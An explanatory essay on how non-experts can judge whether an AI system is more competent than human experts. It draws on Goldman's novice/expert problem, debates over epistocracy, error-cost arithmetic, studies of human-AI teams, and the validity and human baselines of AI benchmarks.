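# How non-experts can judge whether an AI system is more competent than they are

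## Recognising an expert without being one

The novice/expert problem is whether, and how, people can justifiably judge who is an expert in a subject while lacking expertise in it themselves. A novice here is someone who cannot tell from their own knowledge of a subject which answers in it are right. Patients choosing between two surgeons are novices, as are jurors hearing two forensic scientists contradict each other. Plato raised the problem in *Charmides* in the fourth century BC, and the American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its modern formulation in *Experts* (2001).

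The expert a non-expert has to recognise may now be an AI system. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points to medical imaging, where some systems detect disease earlier and more precisely than doctors do, and asks when people should defer to such a system over a human expert. The person who faces that choice is an overseer, someone who must decide whether to rely on an AI system's judgement and who may be able to override it. Overseers can be ordinary users. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) describes a beginner who receives an AI-built spreadsheet, cannot evaluate it, and has to trust the results.

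### An argument with a missing premise

Plenty of people find it natural that whoever knows best should decide. Applied to government, the idea goes by the name epistocracy, meaning rule by those who know more or are more likely to decide correctly. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), coined the word from the Greek for knowledge, in order to argue against the thing. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, lays out the argument in its favour roughly like this:

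1. Political questions have answers that are true or false.
2. Only a small elite knows the true answers.
3. If there are true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Even if the three premises are true, nobody can act on the conclusion yet. A population that wants to hand power to the people who know the answers must first find them, and by premise 2 nearly everyone searching does not know the answers. The argument therefore also needs an identification premise, which is that people who lack the knowledge can tell who has it.

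The wider the gap in competence between an elite and everyone else, the stronger the case for putting the elite in charge, but often the harder it is for everyone else to confirm that the gap exists. A beginner at chess can still find out quickly who the grandmaster is, because anyone can see who won a game. Economic policy does not produce such a clear result, or takes a long time to do so, and many of the questions people want AI systems to answer are more like economic policy than chess.

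The same gap appears at a smaller scale if one replaces the elite with an AI system and politics with radiology. Lange reports that the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski made an argument about human authorities. If a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often if you replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own inferior judgement lowers your accuracy. Lange formulates an AI version of this view and rejects it, but the formulation covers only a "recognised" artificial authority. Lange expressly sets aside how the user came to recognise it, which is most of the difficulty for an overseer.

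### From Plato's doctor to blind trust

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks what use it would be to know what is and is not knowledge in general, without knowing any particular subject. Someone with this ability might be able to tell that a doctor knows something. But to tell that the doctor knows medicine, he would have to examine him on health and disease, which requires knowing medicine himself. Socrates concludes that only another doctor can distinguish a real doctor from someone who pretends to know medicine or sincerely but wrongly thinks he does, and that the same is true in every other field.

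John Hardwig put the modern version more bluntly in papers of 1985 and 1991 that Goldman discusses, where he held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Hardwig accepted that a patient can come to know something by hearing it from a doctor, even though the patient lacks the doctor's reasons. Goldman thinks "blind" is too strong, because it implies that the patient has no rational justification for trusting the doctor over a quack.

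The reply is that a novice can have none of the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. In one of Goldman's two examples, a stranger in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and whether you should believe it depends partly on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. In the other, you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, then open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. In both cases, learning something about the speaker changes what you should believe, even though you haven't learned any mathematics or looked at any cars.

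Some philosophers of testimony, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that people may accept what others tell them by default, without evidence of reliability, unless they have reason not to. Goldman observes that this default doesn't help when two sources conflict, since nobody can accept both. Overseers often face such conflicts. When the system recommends one treatment and the consultant another, a default of trust favours each equally.

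Goldman therefore asks whether novices can make justified judgements about the relative credibility of rival experts while remaining novices. The last condition rules out studying the subject to become an expert; Goldman had in mind limits of time, cost and ability. If an AI system outperforms every human specialist, no amount of study would make the overseer as competent as the system.

### What an expert is

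Goldman defines expertise by its connection with truth. He initially describes experts in a domain as having more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. They must also meet a minimum standard, because someone who is slightly less wrong than a thoroughly deluded public is still not an expert. And they must be able to use their knowledge to reach true answers to new questions, so memorising an encyclopedia is not enough. Expertise is also distinct from a reputation for expertise, and people can have either without the other.

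Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, identifies a problem with the first definition. Someone so cautious that they hardly ever commit to an answer holds fewer false beliefs than most people, but is plainly not an expert. Requiring both more true beliefs and fewer false ones can exclude real experts, since a working scientist who commits to thousands of answers may well hold more false beliefs than a bystander who has never thought about the subject. Grundmann therefore considers a revised definition, on which an expert can answer many questions in the domain and does so reliably. The revision matters for AI systems too, because a system that declines every hard question can still be highly accurate on the rest.

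Experts judge one another by a method that novices cannot use. A chemist assesses another chemist by comparing his claims with her own beliefs about chemistry. She may also ask colleagues whose judgement she has already tested in the same way, but this still depends on her own opinions. A novice has no opinions in the domain, or none he would rely on. He is like a juror who did not see the crime and must choose between two eyewitnesses. Goldman points out that the juror can still learn whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

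Even a specialist can end up in the position of a novice when judging an AI system. A radiologist overseeing a radiology system can judge it as one expert judges another as long as she is the better of the two. Once somebody claims that the system is better, she cannot use her own opinion to check the claim, because the system is said to be more accurate than she is. The cases that matter are those where she and the system disagree about a scan, and in those she sees the same thing whether the system has made a mistake or has caught something she missed.

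Goldman also distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check from their current position, from exoteric statements, whose truth they can. Some statements are esoteric because the novice does not understand the words. Others are in plain language, but the novice still cannot check them, such as "this mole will turn malignant within five years". An esoteric statement can become exoteric when the novice's position changes, as it does in this example once five years have passed.

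### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use to judge rival experts, but does not claim the list is complete. Each has a rough counterpart for AI systems.

| Source of evidence | With human experts | With AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How each expert defends a view and answers the other's points | A system's explanations, or a debate between two systems |
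| Agreement | How many other experts concur | Whether other models, or repeated runs of one model, give the same answer |
| Appraisal by others | Ratings, degrees, licences | Benchmark scores (results on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and outside audits |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert, and what the expert stands to gain | The developer's commercial stake, and what training rewarded |
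| Track record | Past answers compared with what turned out to be true | Logged predictions or decisions compared with outcomes |

### Being right and being in charge

Even if the identification premise holds and everybody can find the people who know, Estlund would still reject premise 3. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some citizens know them better than others, but he denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. Estlund (2009) asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more than the patient, yet the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Hardly anyone has consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. For Estlund, this must be a justification that no "qualified" point of view can reject. Crazy or vicious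 objections do not count, but mistaken ones may, so even if the pope had direct access to God's will, a state could not rightly coerce atheists on grounds drawn from Catholic doctrine.

The hardest case for this position is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give every citizen a vote and educated citizens extra ones. Estlund credits the proposal with avoiding the serious problem of identifying the wise by using education, which is easier to verify, as a proxy. He also grants that education improves political judgement, other things equal. His demographic objection is that the educated part of a population may disproportionately have other features that damage its judgement. For example, if the people who sought education happened to be more racist than the rest, even after getting it, their racism might cancel what the education had added. Estlund only has to show that a citizen could reasonably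 believe this, not that it is true of any actual electorate.

Thomas Mulligan criticises that low bar in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*. He argues that the objection would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy, because a citizen could just as reasonably suspect the ordinary electorate of harbouring biases that outweigh its virtues. He concludes that the standard for a "reasonable" objection is too low if ignorance about a group is enough to meet it. Adam Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025), also argues that the reasoning generalises to democracy. This seems a strong reply to Estlund, but it doesn't help someone trying to find the better judge, because showing that the electorate is equally suspect does not clear the graduates of suspicion.

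Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks that Estlund's argument doesn't rule out some forms of epistocracy, but offers a different reason why expertise need not bring authority. Who decides can affect which options are available. To use invented numbers, suppose a council of experts can carry out only policies worth 4, 5 or 6 because people resist its orders, while an elected assembly can carry out policies worth 7, 8 or 9. Even the assembly's worst choice is then better than the council's best. The same can happen in medicine. A mediocre doctor who can order a biopsy may do better than a system that sees only the scan, even if the system chooses the best diagnosis the scan supports.

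Whether anyone can tell who is more competent is a separate question from whether the people subject to a decision must be able to accept the answer. A small technical committee might have excellent evidence for a system's superiority that most citizens could reasonably doubt, and a whole country might accept a system that is no good. A patient who chooses to follow a diagnostic program has consented to it but still does not know whether it is any better than the doctor. The overseer's problem is the first question, but it bears on the second, because people have better grounds to accept a claim of superiority when they can check some of the evidence themselves.

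### When the candidate is a machine

Non-experts can judge human experts partly by their history. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) draws on the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans for the view that becoming an expert takes both individual accomplishment and recognition by others. Goldman explains that this recognition is informative because a licence shows that established practitioners found the candidate in command of the field's methods and basic facts. An AI system can sit the same examination, but it has not done the years of supervised work that go with it. There is also no settled body to certify AI systems. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), no credible independent infrastructure exists for finding out how well they perform on the topics where stakes are highest. The paper proposes such infrastructure, which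 is a reason for some caution about the claim, but it is plausible that AI judgement has no equivalent of a medical board.

Examinations for people can also be short, because people who have one ability usually have related ones. A doctor who can pass a written test on cardiology can nearly always notice that a patient has stopped breathing, so examiners don't test for that. An AI system may have one ability without the related ones. Lange mentions research in which language models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered, a fault that would make us doubt a human specialist's competence.

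Lange adds that AI systems lack the usual signs of failure because they do not hesitate, doubt themselves or show their reasoning. This is too sweeping for current language models, which often hedge and can write out pages of reasoning. A narrower worry remains, because an overseer has learned what hesitation means from people and has no such experience with AI systems.

Copying and replacing models can also make agreement and track records weaker evidence of competence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and calls them intellectual clones. A thousand instances of one model are close to being literal clones, so their agreement may amount to one opinion. A surgeon's twenty-year record belongs to the same surgeon who will operate tomorrow, but a developer may replace a model within months. The new version is probably better, but the old version's record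 does not show that the new one is better at everything.

The company that trains an AI system, chooses which tests to publish and sells the result is under plenty of economic pressure. This weakens Lange's suggestion that AI authorities may have fewer conflicts of interest than human ones because they work without social or economic pressure. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The figures do not prove distortion, since companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs, but they are a good reason to ask who ran an AI system's tests.

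Novices may also have fewer human experts to ask. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* raises the worry that people learn to evaluate spreadsheet models by struggling to build them, which is work they now hand over to AI.

### Superiority by stipulation

Sean Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to this form. He still rejects it, because he argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people adequate opportunity to build its own record of meaningful moral achievement.

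AI rule escapes the identification problem only because of how the AI is defined. If the AI is more likely to be right than all of humanity together, then it is more reliable on balance, whatever hidden defects it has, and the demographic objection loses its force. This assumption is reasonable for Donahue's purpose, since an objection that survives it is stronger. But citizens judging an actual machine cannot assume this. They must work out whether the machine fits the definition from test results, the developer's assurances and perhaps some history of use.

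At that point a version of the demographic objection applies again. A machine has no social class, but a high score, like a university degree, is a proxy for competence, and the training that produced the score may also have produced faults that the score does not reflect. If anything, the problem is worse than with Mill's graduates, because when an AI system outperforms all humans, no human experts know enough to settle disagreements.

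The definition also omits a comparison between the AI and a group made up of that AI and humans. Estlund takes from Aristotle the idea that even the wisest person usually decides better with others. For example, the top scorer in an examination would lose to the top several scorers working together. Someone who wants the wisest person to rule alone must therefore show that she decides better than every group, including groups she belongs to. Similarly, an AI that outperforms all humans collectively may not outperform the same AI working with humans.

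### Whether a machine can be an expert at all

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that no AI system can be an epistemic expert, however accurate its predictions, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. In their view, a person who properly uses an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it, and that hybrid can be an expert. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine says in *New Publication*, its notice of the article, that large language models cannot be epistemic experts either, and that AI can have at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

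Rico Hauswald would revise the concept of epistemic authority. On the functional view that Lange attributes to him, an epistemic authority is anything better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and it need not hold beliefs or give reasons for them. Lange agrees, arguing that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so accounts that require beliefs must be wrong. Moti Mizrahi replies to Hauswald in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) that nothing can be an authority unless it can take responsibility. Inkeri Koskinen raises a related difficulty about science in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023). On the accepted view, as Koskinen describes it, scientists who depend on work they cannot inspect need to trust one another, and trust, unlike mere reliance, is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do.

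Grundmann raises a case that is awkward for Ferrario and his co-authors' view of understanding. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan saw the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them, and other people were right to defer to him. Perhaps he understood more than he could prove, but people could decide whether to use his formulas without settling that. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) similarly separate authority from expertise. They argue that comparing AI with human experts was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

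An overseer can leave the dispute open and still choose between acting on the system's answer and acting on the answer of a comparator, meaning the person, group or procedure that the system is said to outperform. The choice should depend on which of them is right more often on cases like this one, and by how much when errors are serious. Accountability determines who is responsible for a mistake, which is a good reason to involve a human, but it does not make the human's answer more accurate.

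Whether an adviser understands a subject matters indirectly, because it can affect when the adviser is reliable. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no mathematics but can get instant answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max is not an expert, but his answers are as good as an expert's as long as he can reach his friend. An overseer who relies on Max needs to know when the friend is unavailable. Lange's proposal comes close to listing such occasions for AI systems, using conditions that don't depend on whether the system is really an expert. Under this proposal, users should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or revisit their deference if the question lies outside the domain where the system proved itself, if evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons the system plausibly did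 not consider.

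## What it means to say that an AI system is more competent than a person

Lange's conditions apply only once a system has proved itself, and nobody can prove a claim as vague as "the AI is better than doctors". To make it testable, someone has to specify five things:

1. The task, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows a tumour.
2. The range of cases, including which hospitals the X-rays come from and how common tumours are among them.
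3. The comparator, which might be an average practitioner, the best available expert, a panel, or a person assisted by AI.
4. The measure, such as the share of X-rays labelled correctly.
5. The cost of each kind of error, for example how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to send a healthy patient for a biopsy.

People who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether an AI is better than people if they compare it with different people. In forecasting, the answer once depended on which people the AI was compared with. The ForecastBench benchmark scores the probabilities that people and AI systems give to future events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best language model at the time, GPT-4.5, had an error score of 0.101, worse than the 0.081 of superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional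 record of accurate forecasts. But language models had already overtaken the median forecast of the general public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. By then, the range of cases had become the more important part of the comparison. On a preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as economic statistics, but only two did on questions from prediction markets, which more often need judgement about one-off events. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the 2026 comparison also relied partly on statistical extrapolation of their performance.

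### When the more accurate judge does more harm

Suppose human analysts and software each label the same 1,000 vehicles in aerial photographs as military or civilian, and 100 of the vehicles are military. The analysts correctly label 90% of the military vehicles and 95% of the civilian ones. The software correctly labels 80% of the military vehicles and 99% of the civilian ones.

| | Analysts | Software |
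|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles caught (of 100) | 90 | 80 |
| Military vehicles missed | 10 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles cleared (of 900) | 855 | 891 |
| False alarms | 45 | 9 |
| Correct labels (of 1,000) | 945 | 971 |

The software's accuracy is 97.1% and the analysts' is 94.5%, so the software looks better. It raises 36 fewer false alarms, but it also misses 10 more military vehicles. To compare the harm, let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost *m* units. The analysts' errors then cost 10*m* + 45 and the software's cost 20*m* + 9. The analysts do less harm if

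10*m* + 45 < 20*m* + 9,

which simplifies to 36 < 10*m*, or *m* > 3.6. If a miss costs more than 3.6 times as much as a false alarm, the less accurate judge is the better one to use. (The 3.6 also depends on one vehicle in ten being military.)

Ranking judges by accuracy amounts to setting *m* at 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They surveyed papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy is especially misleading when the thing people are looking for is rare. A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 90% accurate here but would find no military ones.

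The right value of *m* depends on how people use the labels. If an army uses them to warn its troops about approaching convoys, a miss could get soldiers killed, and few commanders would consider a miss less bad than 3.6 false alarms. If the army bombs whatever the judge flags, a false alarm could kill a family, and *m* might be well below 1. The same test results therefore favour the analysts in the first case and the software in the second.

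No test can settle the ratio, because even if it showed how often a missed vehicle leads to an attack, someone would still have to decide how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that developers already make such value judgements when they build a classifier, because the data do not determine how bad each error is. For example, a bank that trains a model to approve loans will get different models from the same records depending on which error it treats as worse. That should be a bad loan if the bank cares most about security, or a rejected good customer if it is keen to take risks.

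Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because they accept hypotheses on less than certain evidence, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only supply probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example, as Karaca retells it, was a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey need the same probability, but they should be free to reach different verdicts on whether the vaccine is safe enough. Jeffrey's division of labour suits overseers of AI systems fairly well. Whoever tests the system can report misses and false alarms separately, and the people who answer for the consequences can choose the ratio for weighing one against the other. Karaca's argument is a reason to also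 ask the developer which ratio, if any, was used in training.

People don't have to agree on an exact ratio. Someone who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should both prefer the analysts. Disagreement affects the choice only when one person puts the ratio below 3.6 and another puts it above.

A comparison between the software and the analysts applies only to the setting at which the software was tested, so before choosing the analysts, an overseer should check whether the software can run on a different one. Many classifiers estimate a probability and flag every case above some threshold. Flores and colleagues show that if the probabilities are accurate, the threshold that minimises harm is the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss does 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm,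 that is 1/4.6, so the software should flag any vehicle with at least a 22% chance of being military. If the software had been using a 50% threshold, the lower one would catch more military vehicles but raise more false alarms, and the software might then do less harm than the analysts.

### Better on average, worse on some questions

People usually describe competence by field, as when they call someone an expert in cardiology, but they rely on experts one question at a time. In *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), Arnon Keren argues that expertise is coarse-grained and authority is fine-grained. Whether someone has authority on a particular question depends on how well-founded their belief about it is, which their general expertise does not guarantee. A cardiologist who has glanced at the wrong patient's chart is still an expert, but she has no authority on whether you need surgery,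 so you could correctly identify her as an expert and still be wrong to follow her advice.

Keren also sees a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing that authority because of who they are. He assumes Raz and Zagzebski's view that an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons. A radiologist who examines each scan closely enough to tell whether the system's answer is well-founded has more or less gone back to reading scans herself.

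A benchmark score is coarse-grained evidence, since it averages over many questions, and a system can have the better average while being the worse judge of an identifiable group of cases. Suppose an AI system and some doctors diagnose the same patients. Nine in ten patients have ordinary symptoms, and with them the AI is right 97% of the time and the doctors 92%. With the remaining tenth, whose symptoms are unusual, the AI is right 60% of the time and the doctors 85%. The overall scores are:

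- AI: 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%
- Doctors: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% = 91.3%

The AI makes fewer errors than the doctors, 67 per 1,000 patients compared with 87. But it makes 40 of those errors on the 100 unusual patients, where the doctors make 15. By the same algebra as before, the doctors do less harm overall if an error on an unusual patient is more than 1.8 times as bad as an error on an ordinary one. That is quite plausible if unusual symptoms tend to indicate rarer and more dangerous diseases.

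If the hospital sends ordinary patients to the AI and unusual ones to the doctors, it gets 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 85% = 95.8% of diagnoses right, which is better than either could do alone. Sending an unusual patient to the doctors instead of the AI raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 25 percentage points, while sending an ordinary patient to them by mistake lowers it by 5. Even imprecise sorting therefore beats using the AI for everyone, as long as fewer than five ordinary patients go to the doctors for every unusual one.

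### Sorting cases in practice

In practice, nobody labels the unusual cases in advance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to sort 3,957 items by whether to trust humans or a model. The items resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive answers. Committees of three human raters got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the humans were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tested many rules for choosing, based mostly on how confident each side was. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule in each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

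*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly larger gain from an earlier experiment. Combining human answers with those of GPT-5-mini raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The humans could have corrected the model on 8.9% of items, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence gave little help in identifying those items.

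The 78.0% in the first experiment probably overstates what a good sorter could achieve, because some of it is luck. If all the items had been yes-or-no questions, a perfect chooser between Sonnet's answers and coin flips would have scored about 83%, since the coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors, even though coin flips contain no information about the answers. The raters surely had some relevant knowledge, but the 78.0% alone doesn't show how many of their useful answers came from knowledge and how many from guessing.

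Pooling human and AI answers avoids the need to sort. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of humans and AI systems made more accurate diagnoses than either did alone, because humans and AI systems made systematically different errors, which cancelled out. This is good evidence that even when an AI system outperforms doctors, including them in the group can make the diagnoses more accurate.

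### The person who uses the AI

In most workplaces, a person sees what the AI recommends and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, and in more than 95% of the systems they covered, a human made the final decision after input from an AI. The paper distinguishes two results that people often confuse. In human augmentation, the person with the AI does better than the person alone. In human-AI synergy, the combination does better than either one alone.

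On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (no synergy). The differences were 0.64 and 0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in units of standard deviation. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

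One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they are at telling when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, overseers are worst at using an AI's advice when the AI is more competent than they are.

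Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with AI agents that find and analyse new studies of generative systems. From 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, they estimate that people working with AI outperform people alone by an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combinations did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Better AI has not eliminated this shortfall, at least in the published studies, which lag behind current models. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work into separate subtasks, but other differences between the studies might explain this correlation.

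There are exceptions to the average. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, the people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%, and the people working with GPT-4o beat both scores. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, people received the AI's advice with an explanation but could not reply to it, and on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people with no AI. Being able to question the AI may explain the difference. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that, in managing stock, people working with a language model scored about 10% higher than either the people or the model alone.

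It is unclear how long such gains will last. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model had also done better than either they or the model did alone. They found that participants probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it works only while people know things that the model does not.

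An AI system that outperforms a person working without it may not outperform a person who uses it. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources and 82% or 85% with an AI system, depending on who gave the first opinion. The AI alone scored 90%. It clearly outperformed the unassisted clinicians, but its lead over the assisted ones was not statistically significant. With 70 clinicians, this does not show that they were equal. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial of 50 physicians in which AI assistance helped less. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

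An AI system can perform much better alone than when members of the public use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a trial in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. The researchers attributed the failure to the interaction between people and models. A patient at home cannot count on 94.9% accuracy, because the patient has to describe the symptoms and make sense of the reply.

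An overseer whose system receives the full case file can often rely on the AI alone, so the important comparison is between always following it and sometimes overruling it. Overruling it improves accuracy only if she is right more often than the system in the cases where she overrules it, which for yes-or-no questions means in more than half of them. She can achieve this even if she is less accurate than the system overall. In the hotel review experiment, people did not, and their involvement lowered accuracy by four points. An overseer can keep a list of her own overrules and check whether she was right more often than the system.

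A claim that an AI system is more competent than people can therefore take this form: "[This version of the system, at this setting] does better than [these people, with or without AI] at [task], on [range of cases]. The measure is [measure], and the claim holds if [one kind of error] is less than [number] times as harmful as [the other]." For the vehicles, it would read: "This version of the software, at its current setting, does better than our analysts do without it at telling military from civilian vehicles, in aerial photographs like the ones we tested, where one vehicle in ten is military. The measure is the total harm from errors, and the claim holds if a miss is less than 3.6 times as harmful as a false alarm."

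## Comparing benchmark scores with human scores

The usual evidence for a claim of this form is a benchmark score. People can take the same test as the AI system, so an overseer can see which score is higher without knowing anything about the subject.

A benchmark's makers start with an ability that nobody can observe directly, then choose a task to stand in for it and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark that tests multi-step mathematical reasoning with grade-school word problems. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the reference answer, the one the test's makers treat as correct, which may be wrong. Whoever runs a test also decides how to word the instructions, which tools the system may use and how many attempts it gets.

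These decisions can change a score a lot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. The single-attempt score is more useful to someone with one question to ask, and the consistency score to someone who plans to leave the system running unattended.

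### Does the test measure the ability claimed?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% of those papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

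These percentages are rough. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read independently, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the tests that appear in product announcements.

Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of how a test can be a good measure of people's ability but not of machines'. The competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A teenager who does well on it can presumably handle larger numbers too, given a calculator. Language models struggled with larger numbers, so their AIME scores did not predict how they would do on similar problems with harder arithmetic.

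Even an overseer who doesn't know the subject can partly check construct validity by seeing which other scores rise and fall with this one. Scores on a test of medical reasoning should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of medical reasoning (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If the medical test ranks thirty models in almost the same order as a trivia quiz does, the medical test may mostly measure how many facts the models have memorised. A high correlation with trivia is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the checks for convergent and discriminant validity to AI and applies them to 56 benchmarks.

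### Who were the people?

Only 32.4% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared models with a human baseline, meaning a score for people on the same test. When there is one, readers often can't tell what it represents. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those reported a time limit for the people tested.

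Comparing an AI system with a doctor who answers from memory in two minutes is different from comparing it with the same doctor given an hour and a library. If the AI system could search the web, the second comparison is fairer. Pay also matters, because people paid a fixed amount per question have a reason to hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use.

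Under the standard, developers should also justify any human score that is neither an average nor the same statistic they used for the model. To see why, suppose three people each get 80% of some yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. An AI system that scores 85% is therefore above their average but below their majority vote.

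GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has unusually informative human scores. Its makers wanted questions that people could not answer by searching the web, so they tested them on highly skilled people from outside each field as well as on experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. An AI system that scored 70% would therefore be better than the experts by one count and worse by the other. The fair comparison is usually with the 65% score, because the system's mistakes are not usually discounted either.

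The non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. They scored 34%, and guessing would have scored 25%. If someone knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, the non-experts' 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and the experts' 65% to knowing 53%.

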